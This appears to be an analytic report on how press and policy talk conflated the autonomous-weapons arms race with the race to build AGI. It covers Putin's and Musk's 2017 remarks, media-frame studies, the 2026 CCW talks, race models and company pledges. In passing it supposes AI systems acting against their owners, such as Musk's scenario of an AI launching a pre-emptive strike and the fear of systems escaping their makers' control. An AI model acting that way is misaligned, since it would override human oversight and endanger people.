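News reports differed on who the "leader" in AI might be. The Associated Press began its report with "whoever reaches a breakthrough" in AI, which makes the contest sound like a race with a finishing line. A report on GantNews referred to "the country that takes the lead". The trade publication AIwire guessed in *Putin* (2017) that Putin meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. The GantNews report went on to discuss Russian military robots and missiles, although none of its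 quotations from Putin were about weapons. AIwire went from Putin's remarks about drones to "an AI dystopia of weaponized drones and other horrors".

The fullest mixture of the two races appeared in Meyer's (2017) *Fortune* article, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Meyer was careful with the facts and corrected the "more excitable outlets" that said Putin was threatening to take over the world with AI. He then wrote that Putin's warning about a monopoly was in line with the fears of Bostrom and Musk that a superintelligence might develop so fast that competing projects would never catch up, leaving power with its developer or, "in the 'Terminator' scenario", with the AI itself. The article ended with a sentence about drone supremacy.

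The comparison is partly fair, since Putin and Bostrom both disliked the idea of a single owner of the best AI. But Bostrom's fear depends on an AI that rapidly improves itself. Putin could have had in mind a country with better factories and drones, which would be powerful but could lose its lead.

The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* connects Putin's remark with the debate on autonomous weapons, and mentions the suggestion that a future with killer robots "could be one without humans". Levine (2017) noted in *Russia, AI, and the future of war* that Putin's more reassuring words were "lost in the din". His own story for Axios then focused on warfare, where AI would play to Russia's strengths, according to Gregory Allen of a Harvard research centre.

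On 4 September, Musk replied on Twitter to The Verge's report on Putin with "It begins", as Mediaite's *Elon Musk Thinks ‘Competition for AI Superiority’ Is ‘Most Likely’ Cause* (2017) shows. He named "China, Russia, soon all countries" with strong computer science, and thought competition between them for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. In another tweet he suggested that one of the AIs might start the war if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. China had already brought the leadership race into the discussion with its July 2017 plan, which called AI a "historic opportunity" for "leapfrog development", according to Kenlan's *China Thinks It Has Found a Way To Surpass the U.S. Military* (2020).

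Musk had combined parts of all three races. He described a competition for leadership that ends in war, as an arms race might. The trigger was a machine that acts without its owner's permission, as in the warnings about AGI, but the machine would not need general intelligence. A narrow system that watched for enemy missiles and had the authority to launch could make the same mistake. Gajanan (2017), in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, compared the scenario to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer almost starts a nuclear war. According to KERO's *Elon Musk predicts World War III*, Musk thought North Korea should be low on the list of concerns for "civilizational existential risk".

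Scroll.in described this as a "race between global powers to acquire artificial intelligence", which is close to what Musk wrote, though "acquire" makes AI sound like a single object that a country either has or lacks. Gajanan also reminded readers that in July Musk had called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Between July and early September 2017, Musk was in the news for his fears about civilisation, companies crushing each other, killer robots and a world war over AI. He was fairly consistent in thinking AI dangerous, but a journalist explaining his view in a paragraph had to cover four dangers.

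### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute made the film *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell. It appeared in November 2017, while the CCW's governmental experts were holding their first meeting. In the film, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

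Russell and the institute meant the weapons race, especially its later stage, when the weapons have spread beyond armies. The drones in the film have no wishes of their own and do what their users want, which made the film a good corrective to *Terminator*. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study of how the American press wrote about AI, reports that the film premiered at a side event of the CCW and went viral. It suggests that the film could explain a small rise in articles about killer robots that year. If so, the press conveyed the right danger, but the study's data cannot show whether the film caused the rise.

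### How common was talk of a race?

The best evidence comes from *Mainframes*, a 2020 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University in Washington. It covers more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019. The researchers looked for any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They also recorded whether the writer or speaker was trying to change something, explain the world or criticise the idea of a race.

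The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most used it to explain rather than to call for change. Abroad, the people who most often used it to call for change came from the French and Russian governments. In the United States, they came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. In 2018, for example, Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, urged the United States to invest more in AI, saying, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it" (quoted in CNAS, 2021).

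For the 2021 study, Imbrie and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared four "frames", or ways of presenting the subject, each identified by particular words. An article had the competition frame if a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It had the killer robots frame if it mentioned AI and included a term such as "autonomous weapons" or "human control". The other two frames were about lost jobs and economic growth.

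| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |

Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 per cent, used any of the four frames. Most of the rest were items such as financial reports and product announcements. So race language was much rarer in the press than the headlines of 2017 and 2018 suggest. But when Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles, they found six that their search should have caught. They describe this as few, but the sample seems to have come from the articles without a frame. If so, the same rate would give about 2,900 missed articles, nearly as many as the search found.

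The peak in 2015 came before Putin's lesson and China's plan. In that year the killer robots frame was almost as common as the competition frame. Imbrie and colleagues link the killer robots peak to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The weapons letter probably raised both frames, because a journalist who quoted a sentence or two from it would use "AI arms race" and "autonomous weapons" in the same article. After 2015, the killer robots frame's share of coverage shrank, while the competition frame's share fell and then levelled off. The number of competition articles still grew, because the press wrote far more about AI. More than two-fifths of them date from 2020.

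These figures are weak evidence of how often writers confused the weapons race with the AGI race, because the competition frame includes every kind of race, even business rivalry, which may be a large part of it. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 competition articles but only 27 of the articles on killer robots. The *New York Times* had 105 on competition and 121 on killer robots. The researchers also had no access to several publications that wrote a lot about AI, including the *Wall Street Journal* and The Verge.

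The killer robots frame has the opposite problem. Its search terms include "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so an article about superintelligence could count as one about killer robots. Imbrie and colleagues give the example of a CNN report on General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, who warned against unleashing robots "that we don't know how to control". Selva was talking about weapons, but loss of control is also the central fear about AGI.

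The researchers also mixed the two races in their citations. *Mainframes* claims that calling the competition an "AI arms race" has consequences for policy, and supports this with a note that cites both the 2013 model, which is about AGI, and articles on the United States and China.

Readers seem to have encountered talk of killer robots and talk of a race mostly in separate articles. The four frames were used 3,540 times in 3,207 articles, so at most 333 articles combined two or more. Of these, 40 combined competition with economic growth, which leaves at most 293 that could have combined competition with killer robots. At least 187 of the 480 articles on killer robots therefore did not use the competition frame, and the real number is probably much higher, since Imbrie and colleagues describe the overlap between frames as low.

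### Why did the races merge?

The simplest explanation is that the phrase "AI arms race" leaves open what the racers want to build. When speakers specified this, as the founders did with "arms race in these weapons", reporters mostly kept their meaning. Putin did not specify it, so each reporter supplied a meaning. This comparison rests on a small number of articles, but it fits what happened among researchers. When GoodAI's staff looked for work on a race to AGI, they came back with an article on military AI that had "AI arms race" in its title.

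Famous people connected the two subjects. Imbrie and colleagues found that articles on killer robots mentioned Musk more than anyone else, and he was at least as famous for his fear of superintelligence, so a reporter writing about him could move from one subject to the other. But this does not explain everything, because Putin had no record of worrying about AGI. Meyer brought Bostrom and Musk into the story himself, perhaps because Putin's claim that the leader in AI would rule the world resembled theirs.

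The *Terminator* films combine the two races in one story, in which a weapons race leads to an AGI disaster. The military builds a computer network to run its weapons, and the network becomes conscious and turns them on humanity. The word "terminator" appeared in 71 of the 480 articles on killer robots, even though the researchers had not searched for it, but about 85 per cent of the articles did not use it. Russell acknowledged to NPR that people often linked robots with warfare in a "post-Terminator culture". Some people, however, used the films to keep the subjects apart. Weld said that he worried much less about Skynet, the network in the films, than about terrorists and lost jobs.

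The technology also overlapped, but in 2017 the overlap was between the weapons race and the leadership race. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, pointed out that the same kind of software tags holiday photographs, identifies products in shops and finds objects in drone video for Project Maven. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) concludes that the line between civilian and military uses will be blurry, and that there will be "many AI arms races" rather than a single military one. Reporters who linked Putin's words about leading in AI to Russian robots were therefore describing a real connection, even if he had not made it himself.

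Horowitz began his article with Putin and Musk but limited it to narrow AI, so the connection did not extend to AGI. He thought that if armies could adapt commercial AI, the technology would spread quickly and the first country to use it would not stay ahead for long. He compared this to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. A leader could stay ahead longer if the important military uses came out of secret defence research, or if only the richest countries and companies could afford the computing power. Even then, its rivals could catch up, and it would not rule the world in the way Bostrom feared.

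## What cooperation did each warning call for, and what came of it?

People who feared autonomous weapons wanted governments to sign a treaty, while those who feared a race to AGI mostly wanted the developers to cooperate, with suggestions ranging from shared safety standards to mergers.

### A ban before the weapons spread

The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons before armies had them in large numbers. Their models were the agreements on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers.

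The CCW is a framework whose bans are in separate protocols. These cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons, as the Turkish channel A News explained in November 2026. To ban autonomous weapons this way, the member states would have to agree on a new protocol by consensus, and it would bind only the states that ratified it.

Governments moved slowly. In December 2016 they replaced their informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which met in November 2017 and again in April 2018. By 13 April, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*. The August meeting ended without consensus on binding restrictions.

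The plan also relied on scientists refusing to build the weapons, which they could do without a consensus. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Conn in 2017 that he did not want his contributions to the field to harm people or start wars. In March 2018 leading AI researchers called for a boycott of a Korean university and its defence industry partner, accusing them of speeding up the race for autonomous weapons. That July the Future of Life Institute published a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

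A boycott can embarrass one university, and a pledge can keep some good engineers away from an arms company, but Ermon was talking about contributions to the field as a whole. A researcher who refuses to work on a weapon still cannot stop an army from using a technique he has published. Defense One's article made a similar point about bans, arguing that most attempts to stop the technology from spreading would fail because AI researchers exchange ideas and staff across borders and private companies do most of the work.

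### Who is racing, and who could check?

Dan Weld hoped there would be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but he was unhappy with the Asilomar principle against one. He told Conn that the principle had no "operational form", since each side could deny that it was racing. Bart Selman of Cornell University agreed that countries should avoid the race, but thought that whether they could might be "a much harder question".

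Weld's objection is stronger against a principle than against a treaty. To decide whether a country is racing, one has to judge how it is responding to its rivals, whereas whether it has broken a weapons ban depends only on its own arsenal, whatever its rivals do. So a treaty could supply the rule that Weld found missing, provided that somebody could tell when a country broke it.

Verification is difficult when only the software makes a weapon autonomous, and Defense One's article called it "challenging at best". Evidence from the battlefield may not show whether a weapon acted autonomously either. A News noted that public information doesn't always establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack, which is also why the Kargu attacks in Libya are hard to classify.

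The weapons bans that the campaigners cited as precedents differ in enforcement. Inspectors enforce the ban on chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

Defense One's article also compared autonomous weapons with cyberspace, where another UN expert group had agreed that international law applied. That group's later talks failed, partly because the great powers wanted different things, and states went on breaking the norms without being punished. The article predicted that the group on autonomous weapons would struggle in the same way. Four months later, the August meeting ended without agreement.

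Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, thought the campaign for a ban was misguided because the race had already begun and governments could only manage it. He also argued that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and engage their own targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them. Software that warns of a missile attack is a possible example. A person would still decide whether to fire back, but might do so because of a false alarm.

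Geist wanted AI and robotics researchers to develop a "security culture". They would monitor new AI weapons and take part in "Track II" diplomacy, unofficial talks between experts from rival countries that could prepare for later arms-control agreements. He was open to treaties but expected them at the end of a long process, while the 2015 signatories needed one before the weapons spread.

Ten years later there was still no treaty, and armed forces were building more autonomy into their weapons. Geist therefore seems to have been right that a ban would not come in time, though this does not show that his own remedy would have worked better.

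### The review conference of November 2026

The question of a binding treaty came up again at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026.

By then the campaigners had a more exact demand than the ban on "offensive" weapons that the signatories had asked for in 2015. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asked for something similar. This approach avoids arguments about which weapons are offensive. A sentry gun that finds and shoots people would be illegal even if it only guarded a border, while a predictable ship's gun that shoots down missiles would be restricted but not banned.

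Treaty negotiations had a good deal of support. In September ministers and UN officials called for them at a forum in New York, which the Future of Life Institute sponsored with six governments, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former political leaders. In October 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The CCW's governmental experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

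Before the conference, seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that drew on Reuters. But a decision required consensus among all 128 parties to the convention. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

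Much of the final bargaining was about whether to "negotiate" or "develop" an instrument. Some delegations refused to accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop", as its Swiss president explained in remarks that Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* relayed from the broadcaster RTS. The instrument will cover how international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. The governmental experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be binding. The member states will presumably have to accept that recommendation by consensus, so the countries that prevented negotiations in 2026 could also prevent a treaty in 2028.

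Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from its ordinary job of reviewing the convention and its existing protocols.

In 2018 the conference's members could agree only to keep talking, but they have now agreed to write a text. Public support among states has also grown, from 26 for a ban to about 100 for binding rules, although these are not quite the same demand. The members still have not settled whether the restrictions should be binding, the question that divided them in 2018.

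Stop Killer Robots had named the UN General Assembly as another possible forum if the CCW could not reach consensus. The assembly decides by vote, so a few states could not stop it from opening negotiations. The treaty against anti-personnel mines also came about outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still stigmatize the weapons. It would do less about the race that the 2015 signatories predicted would begin when one of those powers pushed ahead.

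### Standards, trust and fewer teams

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rival teams build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims and merge into joint projects, because fewer teams and less enmity usually make the race safer in their 2013 model. They did not propose a ban on AGI. They also favoured steering research towards kinds of AI where a team gains very little by being reckless. Teams that trusted each other could then agree to be more careful than any would be alone.

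Tomasik expected governments to build AGI, so his remedy was better relations between countries. He suggested that donors consider how a charity's work might indirectly affect international cooperation.

Susan Craw, a professor of AI, supported the Asilomar principle on race avoidance but told Conn that it would be very difficult to police unless people accepted it. Patrick Lin thought researchers first needed a common culture and lacked one because they came from so many different fields. Conn also asked how teams could check each other's work without giving away trade secrets. The Partnership on AI already existed for this purpose, but its members in 2017 were mostly Western.

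The psychologist Joshua Greene attributed the problem to selfishness. He thought the only reason to race at the expense of safety was a belief that the benefits would go disproportionately to oneself. The 2013 model partly supports his view, because teams in it that do not mind who wins take no risks. But a team can also mind for unselfish reasons, such as a belief that its rival would use AGI to oppress people. Its enmity would then be high too, and it might cut corners with a clear conscience.

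Greene's explanation suggests that rivals should share the benefits. Bostrom discussed this remedy, among others, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that the more each developer expects to gain from a rival's success, the less reason it has to put speed before safety. Rivals could own shares in each other, run joint research ventures, or promise to develop advanced AI only for the common good.

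The 2013 model gives a rough idea of what shareholdings might achieve. If two firms care only about money, and losing the race makes a firm's own business worthless, each has an enmity of 1. If each owns 30 per cent of the other, the loser will be worth 30 per cent as much as the winner, so enmity falls to 0.7. With μ = 1.5 and public information, the risk of disaster falls from 52 to 39 per cent, a useful reduction that still leaves the race very dangerous.

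### What should developers publish?

Bostrom wrote mainly about openness. In 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the companies gave away some of their software. He thought this was probably good for the world in the short term, because it spread useful technology, but he was concerned about the last stages of a race to superintelligence.

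If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader then loses two options that it might need:

- It cannot pause. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working. A leader that stops to do this may hand its lead to someone less careful.
- It cannot accept a slower machine. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can afford to use it.

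With many developers near the front, at least one of them would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

The opposing argument was that openness would keep power over AI from being concentrated. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had said that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. She thought that many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

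Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future, but he still saw dangers in a world with many powerful AIs. If developers build them from the same published code, the AIs may all have the same flaw. Some technologies may also make it much cheaper to attack than to defend. His main example was an engineered microbe, though he also mentioned advanced drones. The more people who can use such a technology independently, the more likely one of them will.

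He therefore gave different advice for different kinds of openness:

| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Useful early on, but dangerous near the end of the race because it brings rivals closer together |
| Safety techniques | Good, if it does not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society to prepare but might make the race worse |
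| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

A developer could follow this advice by publishing freely at first and becoming secretive later. But Bostrom argued that openness reassures others partly because it looks like a promise to share AGI, and a developer who can stop publishing at any time has made no such promise.

### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and promised to use any influence it had over AGI for the benefit of all. It expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, but to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. This policy is close to what Bostrom had recommended, and it has the weakness he identified.

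OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. In the charter, it also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

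In terms of the 2013 model, keeping the promise would remove a team from the race when the race is most dangerous, and let the leader slow down without worrying about OpenAI. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was, and a company that has spent years competing has many reasons to judge its rivals unsafe. The trigger may also come late, because the model's teams are already cutting corners before anyone is sure of winning.

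OpenAI also said in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. This is consistent with its promise to leave the race in some circumstances, but it meant that another strong team was certain to enter the race and would withdraw only if those circumstances arose.

OpenAI was still citing the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which presents it and a limit on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The limit was intended to keep OpenAI from being tempted to release something catastrophically dangerous for the sake of unlimited profit.

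In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), listed five principles for the company in *Our principles* and did not repeat the promise. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI had not withdrawn the promise, which was still in the charter on its website in June.

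Under the charter, OpenAI would help a rival finish first, while under Altman's principles it would work with rivals on a shared problem and then continue its own work. Collaboration could start earlier and would not require anyone to admit defeat, so a large company may be more likely to carry it out. But Altman did not say who would decide when the collaboration should begin, or what would happen if other companies declined.

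He also wanted AI to be in the hands of as many people as possible rather than a few companies, an argument Musk had already made for openness. This goal is hard to reconcile with merging teams, which the 2013 model supported, and the disagreement is about which danger is worse. A single AGI project would have no rival to race against, but nobody else could check how it used its power.

### When would rivals keep their word?

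Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies would cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They imagined two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners. For one of the companies, let a be the value of the outcome if both are responsible, b if only it is, c if only its rival is, and d if neither is. Let p be the probability, in its own estimate, that its rival will be responsible. Then it does better to be responsible if

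pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Five factors make this more likely:

- High trust: p is higher.
- Shared upside: a is higher, so the companies gain more when both are responsible.
- Low exposure: b is higher, so a responsible company loses less if its rival cheats.
- Low advantage: c is lower, so a company gains less by cheating.
- Shared downside: d is lower, so both lose more if both cut corners.

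Suppose that a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. A responsible company expects 3p, and one that cuts corners expects 3p + 1. Cutting corners is always better, even if the company is certain that its rival will be responsible. Trust helps only if something else changes too:

| Change to the example | Trust needed for responsible development |
|---|---|
| None | No amount is enough |
| Shared upside (a rises to 5) | More than 50% |
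| Low advantage (c falls to 2) | More than 50% |
| Low advantage and low exposure (c falls to 2, b rises to 0.5) | More than 33% |
| Low advantage, low exposure and shared downside (c falls to 2, b rises to 0.5, d falls to 0.5) | Any trust at all |

This is why a statement of principles is seldom enough. Craw thought the Asilomar principle would work only if people accepted it, but in the first row of the table a company has a reason to break it even if everyone else has accepted it.

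Governments can change companies' incentives to invest in safety. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from moving quickly, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their best explanation was that customers, courts and regulators make it expensive to sell unsafe products. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge whether a system is safe and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. An AI company can also move to another country to avoid regulation, and a disaster could cost more than the company can pay.

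An industry can also regulate itself, with mixed results. American nuclear power companies inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

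Real companies choose many times whether to cooperate, which should make cooperation easier than in the table. But Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single choice. They also thought, in line with the 2013 model, that cooperation would be harder between close rivals. Very rapid progress and close rivalry would both be most likely near the end of a race to AGI, when cooperation would matter most.

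They did not assume that such a race was under way, since being first is not always an advantage in business and AI companies might compete indefinitely. They said their analysis dealt with more pessimistic scenarios. They advised correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening AI development to more oversight and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards.

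### Why neither remedy covers the other danger

A ban on autonomous weapons would not restrict AGI research. The ban depends on what a weapon does, so a laboratory that builds no weapons would comply with it however careless it was. The instrument that the CCW's experts are developing also concerns humanitarian law, which applies to armed conflict, so it would not cover an AI system that escaped its makers' control in peacetime.

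A ban on weapons would not slow AGI indirectly either. Bostrom pointed out that a developer could keep the code for an autonomous weapon secret, and that he had heard nobody argue for publishing it. But most basic AI research is not for any particular application. The same learning algorithm might help a drone recognise a soldier and a laboratory build AGI, and no one has suggested that a weapons treaty should forbid the algorithm.

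Safety standards agreed between laboratories would do just as little about weapons, since armies are not party to them. If an army adopted them anyway, its weapons would become more reliable. That would protect its own troops and perhaps some civilians, but it would not stop the weapons from spreading, because warlords would want reliable weapons too.

Scientists who refuse to take part also affect the two races differently. If careful engineers refuse to build autonomous weapons, armies will probably get them later and in a worse form, which was the purpose of the 2018 pledge. Careful researchers who refuse to build AGI may leave the less careful ones with fewer competitors. OpenAI gave a similar reason for developing AGI itself.

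Sharing safety technology could help in both races, but only to prevent accidents. During the Cold War the United States developed permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It later shared the technology openly, because it was also safer if other countries' weapons could not go off by mistake. Defense One's article cited this as a model for AI. The major armed forces could commit to testing standards and to fail-safes or "circuit breakers" for AI systems. This would reduce the danger Scharre described, of armies rushing out untested software, and AGI developers could share safety techniques for the same reason. But the United States kept its nuclear weapons, and safeguards on autonomous weapons would not remove those weapons either.

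Limits in a supplier's contract, such as those Anthropic tried to set on autonomous weapons, are a weak substitute for a ban. In February 2026 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said, in response to the US Department of War's ultimatum over those limits, that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to turn the limits into law, though such a law would not bind any other country's army.

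## Did talk of a single AI race make cooperation harder?

A weapons treaty and a common safety standard both require rivals willing to make a deal. By late 2017 some researchers suspected that constant talk of a race was making rivals less willing.

### The case against race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), both at Cambridge, distinguished an actual race to develop AI from the story that there is one in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, and thought either could do harm. They wrote the paper in November 2017, about ten weeks after Putin's and Musk's remarks, and presented it in February 2018 at a conference on AI, ethics and society, where it shared the best paper prize.

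They had in mind a race for "strategic advantage", sometimes military but often broader. Their examples of real competition were companies competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and China's ambition to lead the world in AI, so they were mostly describing the leadership race. But the harms they feared came from the other two debates. Contestants might cut corners on safety and governance, as in the 2013 model, and conflict might become more likely, which is the usual fear about an arms race. They briefly explored other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration.

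The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. People who hear that there is a race behave differently because of it.
2. Rivals abroad hear the talk as a threat and respond.
3. People would believe a more cooperative description.

Developers might cut corners even if nobody abroad paid attention to talk of a race. The danger of conflict depends on how foreign governments react to that talk, and the remedy works only if the new description convinces people.

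Judging by Richardson's equations, talk that leads governments to read more into each other's moves could do much more damage than talk that only makes them angry. The two identical countries, with reaction coefficients of 0.5 and grievances of 1, settle at 2 units of arms each. If hostile talk doubles their grievances, they settle at 4. If it instead makes them react more strongly to each other's arms, raising their reaction coefficients to 0.9, they settle at 10.

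### What the critics were objecting to

Elsa Kania, writing in Defense One in April 2018, focused mainly on the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces. She accepted that they were competing, but thought "arms race" too simple because AI is not a weapon and its effects go well beyond war. Unemployment from automation, for example, could be highly destabilising. The phrase also left out the extensive cooperation among AI researchers and companies, including American and Chinese ones.

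She was no more hopeful about a ban on autonomous weapons than people who believed in an arms race, partly because the Islamic State was already using cheap commercial drones for reconnaissance and air support. But unlike the 2015 signatories, she doubted that fully autonomous weapons were imminent, because the technology was brittle and armies might not want to give up control.

Heather Roff, another Cambridge researcher, objected in 2019 to using military language for competition in "all sectors of multiple economies" as well as in warfare. In the passage Mecklin quotes, she calls this "not really an arms race" and warns that the label could lead to policies that escalate rivalry and make actual conflict more likely. She was writing about the leadership race, including its military side. In the same issue of the *Bulletin*, the cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak agreed that it was not an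 arms race but didn't find this reassuring. She thought people should worry more about how China's rise might disrupt the global order.

In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review essay for *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding also wrote about the race for leadership between the United States and China. They complained that people exaggerated China's strength. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030. The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee argued in his book *AI Superpowers* that China's entrepreneurs and vast supply of data would soon let it match or overtake the United States.

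Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that data is mostly useful for the questions it is about. Chinese companies might be unbeatable at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want, but that skill has little bearing on the military balance. They also thought China's government plans usually fell short of their goals. Analysts, Kania among them, had cited a $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund as a sign of the country's edge, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its semiconductor business in 2017 alone.

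None of these critics was writing about a race to AGI. Showing that economic competition is not an arms race does not address the 2013 model, in which a few teams compete for a single prize.

### Does race talk change what people do?

Zwetsloot and colleagues counted fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 in late 2018. But coverage of AI was also growing fast, and the share of it that used such language had peaked in 2015.

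Companies evidently thought that talk of a race with China worked on policymakers. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, traces how they used it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in fields such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that in Washington you can attach the word China to anything "and you can get it done".

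Politicians use the argument too. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that the arms-race narrative holds back regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

This is good evidence that people reach for the race when they want something. It is weaker evidence that the race gets it for them. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, but China was really investing in military AI, so the request might have grown without the slogan. The same slogan has also supported opposite policies:

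| Who spoke of a race | What winning meant | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration officials, after ChatGPT | Building AGI before China | To deny China advanced chips |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | A world that runs on American technology | To sell American chips widely, even to China |
| Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI | Getting AI into war-fighting fastest | More military spending on AI |

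All three rows come from Transformer's account. If the idea of a race could justify both withholding chips and selling them, it did not decide the policy by itself. It probably made caution harder to defend, since opponents could say that any delay would help China.

Surveys of the American public do not show much of an effect. The most relevant experiment is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a research group on AI governance that began at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Everyone in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

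- A National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to common humanity.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The official's call to stay ahead made little difference. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. Hawking's article also mentioned catastrophic war but had no clear effect, so Musk's result may be due to the speaker or the wording, or partly to chance.

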